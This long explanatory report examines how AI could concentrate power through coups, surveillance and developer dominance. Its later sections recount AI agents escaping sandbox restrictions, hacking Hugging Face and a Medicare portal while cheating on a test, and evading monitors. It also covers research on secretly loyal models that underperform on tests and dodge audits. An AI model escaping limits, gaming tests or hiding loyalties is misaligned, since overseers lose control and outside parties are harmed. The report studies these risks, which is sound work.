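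He considers four remedies. Halting all technological progress would be a catastrophe, so he prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Improving people's motives would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate the world could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then save the world only if the number needed fell between those two numbers, a chance of about 6%.

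The remaining options are policing and world government. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when someone appears to be preparing an attack. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would also require a world authority, because an attack could begin in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

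Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Surveillance could also fail to stop wars between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at controlling their own people. He still sees a case for building the system early, because it would take years to complete and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Governments could leave it mostly switched off until it was needed. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve its use.

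The system could do enormous harm even if nobody abused it on purpose. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. His definition of devastation counts deaths and lost output, which makes it easy to overlook a peaceful and prosperous tyranny that lasts for centuries. His evidence for the danger from private users is mostly a thought experiment, whereas governments have murdered millions of people.

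Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories and their suppliers. These would reduce the danger from the most worrying technology without watching everybody. His full system would need officials who refused to misuse it, but the AI that watched the public could replace those officials.

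## How could a government use AI to escape all checks?

Leaders who want to escape the law have always needed other people to carry out their illegal orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police were slow to act, and legislators got past them and voted the decree down within three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited the quick vote partly to how half-heartedly soldiers and police had carried out his orders.

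*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The argument concerns AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The paper says this is far beyond the AI of 2025. Software has advanced quickly since then, but no army has robots that could replace its infantry.

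### Why coups have needed people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and few of them required the whole army. A few battalions can be enough if the other units stay out of it. Those units are more likely to stay out if they believe the coup has already succeeded, so plotters try to look like winners from the start. But soldiers in an established democracy are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer who hears of a plot there has good reason to think it will fail.

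Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each of them independently has a 1% chance of warning the authorities. The chance that nobody warns them is less than 1%. If the same coup needs only ten people, the chance that nobody warns them is about 90%.

People asked to join a coup may refuse unless they expect others to join, and any of them could tell a journalist. Machines that obey one person would remove both problems for the plotter. Forethought adds that a leader who took power this way could then replace his closest allies with AI as well. Even dictators have had to keep some supporters happy, so this would concentrate power more than any past coup has.

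### Singular loyalty

Forethought uses the term singular loyalty for AI systems openly built to obey one leader instead of the law or an institution. It doesn't expect governments to get such systems by default, because legislators, journalists and the armed forces would probably insist that military AI obey the law. But it worries that their demands would be too weak or would leave hard cases undecided.

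The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he can reasonably ask for military robots that follow his orders. This could cause trouble if his orders are illegal. During a crisis with a rival power, the army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without deciding which comes first if they conflict. Today's military AI follows instructions while human operators make sure that its use is legal. A robot with no operator would have to judge whether orders are legal, and would sometimes have to refuse a general who insisted that his order was lawful. Officers may not want robots that dispute their orders in battle.

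Robot guards may also lack the information they need to recognize an illegitimate order. For example, a president might order them to close the parliament, citing a bomb threat. A human captain might remember that legislators are due to vote on impeachment that afternoon and suspect that the threat is false. A robot that knows only about the bomb threat would have no reason to refuse. A leader with good AI lawyers could prepare such justifications in advance and test which ones the robots accept.

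In a civil service, AI loyal to one leader would work more slowly and without violence. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack staff, a shortage that AI would remove. Suppose a tax office normally audits 1% of returns, and one return in five contains an error that carries a penalty. Among 10,000 donors to the opposition, the office would penalise about 20. If AI let it audit all of them, while still auditing 1% of everyone else, it would penalise about 2,000, all of them correctly. Human auditors might refuse or leak an order to target donors this way. Forethought is most concerned about loyal AI in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

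Singular loyalty is open, so other people can object before the systems are in use. That makes it easier to stop than a secret loyalty, which someone hides in a model during development.

### From a lawful purchase to a leader no court can stop

Forethought describes several short scenarios that together form one path by which the government of an established democracy could escape all checks. First, a popular president buys AI for the ministries through an ordinary tender, promising shorter queues and lower costs. The contract requires the systems to prioritize presidential directives and run only a minimal legal check. Some officials resign in protest. Opponents sue, but the judges let the purchase go ahead because a president is entitled to direct his own staff.

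Over the next few years, AI replaces most of the people who collect taxes, prepare prosecutions and run elections. The government prosecutes its opponents for real but minor offences that it ignores when its friends commit them. The president also has better AI than anyone else for campaign messages and political strategy, and his party wins by a landslide. His AI then shuts down the power grid in a cyberattack. He blames a foreign country, declares an emergency and puts automated units on the streets of the capital.

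When the president dissolves the legislature, the highest court rules that he has broken the constitution. In the United States, the US marshals enforce such rulings, but they are part of the Justice Department and so answer to the president. Alexander Hamilton admitted in 1788 that courts depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. When the governor of Arkansas defied a court order to let black pupils into a Little Rock school in 1957, President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce it. A court that rules against the president depends on people in the executive to obey the judges instead of him. In this scenario, machines that obey the president have replaced most of those people.

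Many things have to go right for this president. If the path has five steps and he has a 50% chance at each, he has a 1 in 32 chance of completing all five. But each success makes the next step easier, since a president who controls prosecutions has less to fear from the opposition. If his chance rises by ten points per step, from 50% at the first to 90% at the fifth, his overall chance is about one in seven.

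The landslide election win is the least convincing step, because it requires the president's AI to be far better than what his opponents can buy. The other steps depend less on superior AI. A government with ordinary AI and an obedient automated police force could ignore a court even after a narrow win.

### Four tools of lasting repression

A government that already holds power can impose lasting repression without a coup by making itself impossible to remove. Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how cruel they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and most people have limits. He lists four uses of AI that could remove those limits: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. All four tend to help whoever is already in charge. He sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons and strategic advice in defending democracies, but calls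 mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate.

Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Drones don't always favour the stronger side, and they have helped Ukraine resist a stronger invader. But Ukraine is a state with factories, a budget and allies, all of which a protest movement lacks, and a government can ban its citizens from owning drones.

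Surveillance favours governments because they already keep tax and identity records and can force telephone companies to hand over more data. Amodei thinks a powerful AI that read everyone's messages could list all the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so, and detect disloyal groups before they grew. East Germany tried to do this with people. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million citizens, but couldn't save the regime. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. The Stasi knew a great deal about the government's opponents, but that night the government also needed men who were willing to shoot, and a government with both AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would not need them.

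In propaganda, a government's advantage comes from deciding which AI systems people can use, since it can license some chatbots and block others. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) notes that Chinese AI models won't answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, and that Russia wants models that teach patriotism and traditional values, although its own models are poor. Amodei fears a much stronger influence, a personal assistant that studies someone for years and gradually shapes all their opinions. His evidence is that some people already fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that AI can strongly influence vulnerable people, but they fall far short of showing that it could brainwash most of a country.

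Even if the opposition can also ask an AI for strategic advice, the advice is more useful to a ruler, who has more power to act on it. A ruler can follow a good plan by moving troops, changing a budget or appointing a judge, while an opposition leader may only be able to call a meeting. AI could also fix an old weakness of dictatorships, where frightened subordinates tell the ruler what he wants to hear, but only if it were honest with him. Developers have had trouble training AI not to flatter its users.

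### When recording is legal

Laws against government spying often depend on the fact that nobody can listen to everything. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but a conversation on a street corner is usually less private than one at home. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record all public conversations. The government had little reason to do so in the past, because nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them, work out what each person meant, and combine the results into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties.

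Some invented figures show how much AI could cut the cost of surveillance. A million street microphones that each record for 16 hours a day produce 5.84 billion hours of sound a year. Listening to it all would take nearly three million full-time workers, who would cost about $117 billion if each earned $40,000. If AI can process an hour of speech for ten cents, the bill falls to $584 million, which a large government could easily afford. The government could then carry out mass surveillance using recordings that were already legal.

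American courts might not accept this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records. The judges reasoned that a long record of someone's movements reveals much more than a single sighting on a public road. The same reasoning could protect a year of public conversations, but no one can be sure until a case reaches the court, and by then the microphones might have been running for years. Amodei wants new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to settle the question. Domestic surveillance was also one of the issues in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

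### Does AI surveillance work?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of this question, though its data come from before chatbots were widely used. It compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchases, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

The economists first asked whether unrest led local police to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers usually vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the economists made a second estimate using only unrest that the weather helped to predict. Thunder and rain affect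 whether people gather in the street, but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. The second estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy more cameras where they expect more trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again, checking whether conditions that favoured unrest increased it less where the police already had more facial recognition. A one standard deviation increase in the technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

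The result for AI alone is statistically fragile. In the simplest analysis, if the technology did nothing, chance would produce an effect that large about one time in 20. The evidence is somewhat stronger after adjusting for population. The study counts incidents, so it also can't show whether people became less angry or more afraid. Beraja and colleagues deny that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

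They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. So even fairly simple AI seems to have replaced some of the officers who would face a crowd, which matters for the argument about willing helpers. The technology also spread. Companies produced about 49% more software within two years of winning a contract that followed unrest, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

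### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence shows more about what governments are trying to do with AI than about whether it works. In May 2026 the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) described a leaked surveillance platform built for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. It seems to be a demonstration version, but it contains information about real foreigners. A former correspondent for the *Telegraph* found that it had recorded her at one road junction 78 times and mapped her associates. HRIC also reports that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, is developing AI that estimates people's "political risk" before they take any public action. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly called China an extreme case of how widespread surveillance can become.

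Russia shows how governments can use old recordings. According to Global Voices, a 15-year-old girl was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in February 2026. A pensioner whom police identified from surveillance footage got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Police may have found both without AI, but AI would let them search every recording in the country for such offences. People who know this have reason to keep quiet before police arrest anyone.

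Democracies use some of the same technology. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems: American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch system called Slimme Check, Israel's Lavender, Russia's Sfera and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Officials reused administrative data for policing, rules had gaps, and staff who were supposed to check the AI's output often failed to do so. When a system was split among many agencies and companies, no one was clearly responsible for the whole.

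This comparison can't show how common such systems are, since Sania and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to study. Similar weaknesses also don't lead to equal harm. The Xinjiang platform helped police pick people for detention during a campaign of mass internment. Slimme Check screened welfare applications in Amsterdam, and the city dropped it after a trial found it was biased. Amsterdam's ability to publish the trial results and change course matters more than any feature the two systems share.

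Evidence about the United States is thinner. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump* cited reports that the Department of Homeland Security was using AI to flag social media posts for "extremist rhetoric", a term vague enough to include lawful speech. It also repeated an allegation that the Environmental Protection Agency had scanned employees' messages for disloyalty to President Trump, which the agency denied. The allegation is unproven, but if true, it would be an early sign of the loyalty checks on civil servants that Forethought fears.

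### Deterrence, rivals and courts

Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would stop a government with powerful AI from conquering other countries. AI might find the submarines that carry the missiles, manipulate the people who operate them, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. The government might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. Amodei admits that these things may prove impossible. More fundamentally, deterrence protects states from each other but doesn't protect citizens from their own government, because nobody can credibly threaten to bomb a country to stop its government from oppressing the people who live there.

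Rival states with equally good AI could also restrain each other, because each could match the other's drones and cyberdefences. The balance may not last, since AI that helps to build better AI could turn a small lead into a large one. Competition could make a country safer from foreign conquest, but it also makes a coup at home more likely. Forethought expects armies that fear falling behind to automate faster and spend less time checking whose orders the machines follow.

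Courts are the best of these protections against a domestic seizure of power, but mainly before military AI is deployed. A judge who strikes down the original AI contract can expect human officials to comply. After deployment, a ruling matters only if the AI obeys it. Governments could train military AI to accept a court's veto, but Forethought warns that AI which deferred completely to judges would let the judges seize power. Human soldiers, by contrast, would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. The AI could instead predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, or interpret the law for itself, but someone would have to define good faith, and lawyers would look for loopholes. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing such systems on a huge number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

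Even if deterrence and rivalry kept a repressive state from threatening other countries, it could still be a disaster for its own people. Amodei compares this possible outcome to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three empires can't defeat each other and each oppresses its own population. Foreign governments seldom overthrow a dictator who leaves them alone, and some would rather sell him technology. Global Voices describes a trade in surveillance tools among China, Russia, Iran and other autocracies that also involves Western technology.

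Exiles may still be in danger. In September 2026, HRIC (2026) summarised Anthropic's account of a suspected Chinese operation that used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, Tibetan organisations and a church in Taiwan. The operators also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) concede in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that knowledge of such operations is incomplete, because governments hide them and reporting them is risky for victims. Anthropic could detect this operation because the operators used its own model, but it could not have seen the same work done with an open-weight model on a government's own computers.

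## What danger does a single developer pose?

A developer could deliberately use its models to take power, or cause a disaster through carelessness. Nobody has shown that any developer has tried to take power this way, so the case for that danger depends on an argument about what faster AI progress would make possible. The evidence of carelessness is much stronger, and most of it comes from the summer of 2026.

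### How a few months' lead could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra begins by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software companies already need AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may soon need it to catch automated fraud, and police may need drones to stop other drones.

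As long as several companies have equally good models, a ministry that distrusts one company's model can use another's to check it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra expects the leading company to pull away if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because each model would help to build a better one. A lead of a few months could become a gap in ability so large that neither human institutions nor any competing AI could defend against the leader's system, which is Claude in her example, and people would have to rely on that same system for protection.

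The police and the armed forces could come to depend on a single developer's models. If those models obeyed the developer's chief executive instead of the government's chain of command, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The developer could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The gap could grow once AI has fully automated AI research. Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote its report on coups. He gave a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates, a ninefold speedup.

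Suppose the leading AI company is three months ahead of its closest rival. Once it has fully automated its research, it works at nine times today's pace for four months, then slows to today's pace. The rival does the same three months later. The table shows each company's progress from the point of full automation, in months of work at today's pace.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Rival | Gap |
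|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 18 | −1 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| 7 | 39 | 36 | 3 |

At the faster pace the gap reaches 27 months, instead of staying at three as it would have at today's pace. That is most of the distance between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart. Progress has not accelerated nearly this much so far. If every company worked at 1.9 times the old pace, as METR measured at Anthropic, a three-month lead would be worth a little under six months of progress at the old pace.

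The gap in the table also closes. It exceeds 18 months for only about three months, so the leader would have to turn it into lasting power quickly or hold its rivals back. Forethought suggests the leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their work. If the fast pace never slowed, the gap would stay at 27 months even without such measures. Cotra's argument therefore depends on how long the acceleration lasts as well as how strong it is. Davidson himself thought three years of progress in four months was less likely than not.

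Rising costs could also reduce the number of rivals. Forethought reports that the cost of developing a leading model grows about 2.5-fold a year, which few companies can afford for long. But the computing power needed to match an existing model falls to about a third each year, so others can replicate older models cheaply. More than twenty groups trained models near the frontier between 2020 and early 2025, compared with four in the previous two decades.

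A company might even outgrow the state without breaking the law, a path that Forethought mentions but doesn't analyse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company produces 5% of a country's output and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After eight years it would produce more than half of the country's output. A government could tax the company or break it up long before then, unless it already depended on the company's money.

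### Secret loyalty

The chief executive in Cotra's scenario needs models that still obey him after the government has bought them. No sensible government would buy models that did so openly, so Forethought worries about secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI is built with a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. It would work normally for its customers and pass their tests, but would help that person or group when it had the chance.

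At present, a chief executive would find it hard to make AI systems secretly loyal to himself, because it takes a lot of technical work and any engineer who noticed could object or tell a journalist. But if AI systems did the research and answered only to him, he could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation. That generation would help build the one after it, and the loyalty could eventually reach military robots without any other person knowing. An official, an employee or a foreign spy could try the same thing, but Forethought thinks a developer's leaders are the most likely to succeed.

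Researchers have begun to test whether auditors could find such a loyalty. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of them secret geopolitical loyalties, to compare ways of detecting them. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviours. Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained open-weight models of three sizes to urge harmful actions in favour of one politician in a few situations, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. Tests based only on the models' answers could hardly distinguish them from normal models. The tests worked better when the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, but they still caught little.

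A loyalty this narrow would be of limited use in a coup. Forethought describes a model that works flexibly for its master wherever it can. Such a model would have to act on its loyalty more often, which gives auditors more chances to catch it, but it would also be far more capable than the models in these experiments and might recognise a test. Auditors might do better if they could inspect the training data and the model's inner workings, but a developer can refuse to show them for security reasons. According to Forethought's summary of a research agenda on secret loyalties, whether anyone could find a loyalty in a finished model and remove it is still an open question.

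*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is more hopeful, because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular. Only a few executives at a leading developer could plausibly order one, so auditors could start by testing its models for loyalty to each of them.

The closest thing to a real case of a model secretly loyal to its developer was probably an accident. A released model from xAI looked up the views of the company's founder, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its own origin. If that is right, a model can favour the head of the company that built it without anyone planning it, and an auditor who found such behaviour would struggle to prove intent.

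### Exclusive access

A chief executive with much better AI than everyone else might be able to stage a coup even if the government bought nothing from the company. Forethought uses the term "exclusive access" for cases where only a few people can use AI this far ahead. Many of a developer's employees now use its newest models because their work requires it. If AI does that work, a few executives could restrict everyone else's access on security grounds and exempt themselves. They could then use the model to plan a conventional coup or to take control of an army's robots by hacking them. Forethought does not say how many executives would want to do this.

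The public might not know that such a model existed. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, developers did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on tests if the person it was loyal to told it to.

Internal models had become a practical concern by November 2026. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays an Axios investigation, says unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic outperform anything on sale in mathematics, science and AI research. Employees said the models were also harder to control and that the public might never get some of them. As one sign of the models' ability, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from a research version of Claude. Two communities that develop proof-checking software said they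 had verified the proof.

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from private misuse, but it widens the gap between the company and everyone who might need to resist it. The model can also still do harm there. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a policy that OpenAI published in November, explains that the risk rises once employees use a model in their own work, because they may give it access to the internet, their messages and the company's code.

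### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The worst accident so far came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while searching for answers to the test.

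The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. They did all this while trying to cheat on a test, but the break-in didn't raise their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training.

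OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, the company repaired a damaged system and restarted the tests. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

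Outsiders could examine only part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But OpenAI had set the terms, and Fortune (2026) reports that these covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

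Governments learned of other incidents much later. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It obtained non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails the government released. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

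The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his apology. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

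The American incidents were milder. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI research lab Transluce found evidence of a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Another agent used login details it had found online to get census data that were already public. The incidents happened over the summer, and OpenAI said in late September that it had told the agencies "in recent weeks", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

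OpenAI kept quiet about at least one incident involving its AI agents until outsiders published it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the activity and shut it down, which is likely but not certain.

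OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because it has searched harder. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records and had notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites, but it has admitted to break-ins elsewhere, as have Meta and Google. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

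Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the stolen data seem to have had little value. But the incidents show that a developer can lose track of its most capable models for weeks. Agents that ignore their instructions make a deliberate seizure of power harder in one way, because an executive can't count on them. But monitoring missed 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, by the count in Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, and it might also miss an executive secretly using the same machines for himself.

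### What became of the promises to pause

Developers had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

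The change is defensible, because a company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But the new condition lets Anthropic carry on in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". The policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa describe the pattern behind his complaint, in which each company sees the danger but won't slow down because a competitor won't.

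Companies have nevertheless paused development. On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI escaped its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access by the time it announced the restart in October. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety requirements, and released GPT-6.2 Astra to professional users on 17 November.

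Anthropic's pause was longer and did not follow a particular accident. On 30 November, Amodei delayed the first and most expensive stage of training the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work. The delay came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when investors might have preferred speed.

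The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of good faith than a written policy. But each company decided how long to pause and what counted as safe enough to resume. Amodei himself wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

### Rivals, police and seizure

A company that wanted to take over a country would still face serious obstacles, starting with its competitors. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to a programming tool owned by Musk's SpaceX, because it doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a new agreement in December with stronger protections for OpenAI. The tool also offers other companies' models, so its owner could have managed without OpenAI's, whereas a government in Cotra's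 scenario would have no second supplier.

Competition also makes developers more careless. Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make the models safe. She prefers two rules for developers, one on access and one on loyalty, enforced by an outside body.

Companies also lack a state's legitimacy and its police. Few citizens would obey a chief executive who declared himself ruler, and Hume would have said that he could not rule without willing helpers. The East India Company ruled Bengal, but it had its own army. Sharma and Monalisa reply that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private firms build, and they cite Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. But selling software to the police does not give a company command of them, because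 officers can ignore the software's output. The lack of legitimacy and police matters much less if machines carry out the orders, since a police force secretly loyal to the company would give it the helpers it lacked while the government still appeared to be in charge.

The best reason to doubt this danger is that a government can take control of a company. It can send soldiers to the company's data centres or cut off their electricity. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the American restrictions of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed. One reader who replied to Cotra's essay thinks that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

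That is probably right for the companies of 2026, but only if the government finds out in time. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in after 83 days, and in that time a developer working at nine times today's pace would make about two years' progress. If the army already ran on the company's AI, the company might also be able to switch off the forces sent to take control of it. And if the models had a secret loyalty, it would remain after the government took over.

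## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, a leading developer, for refusing to let the military use its AI without limits. The dispute is the best-documented case so far of a developer trying to restrain a government, and of a government using its power against a developer. Two federal courts have ruled on it, with opposite results.

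### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the public one, so officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human decision.

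These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had handed over a model, it couldn't change the model or switch it off. It also couldn't see what the military asked the model, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. He objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

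Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denying that the department wanted mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed mostly about who should decide whether a particular use fell into either category.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

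Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while forcing Anthropic to supply it implies that the military needs it.

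Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon.

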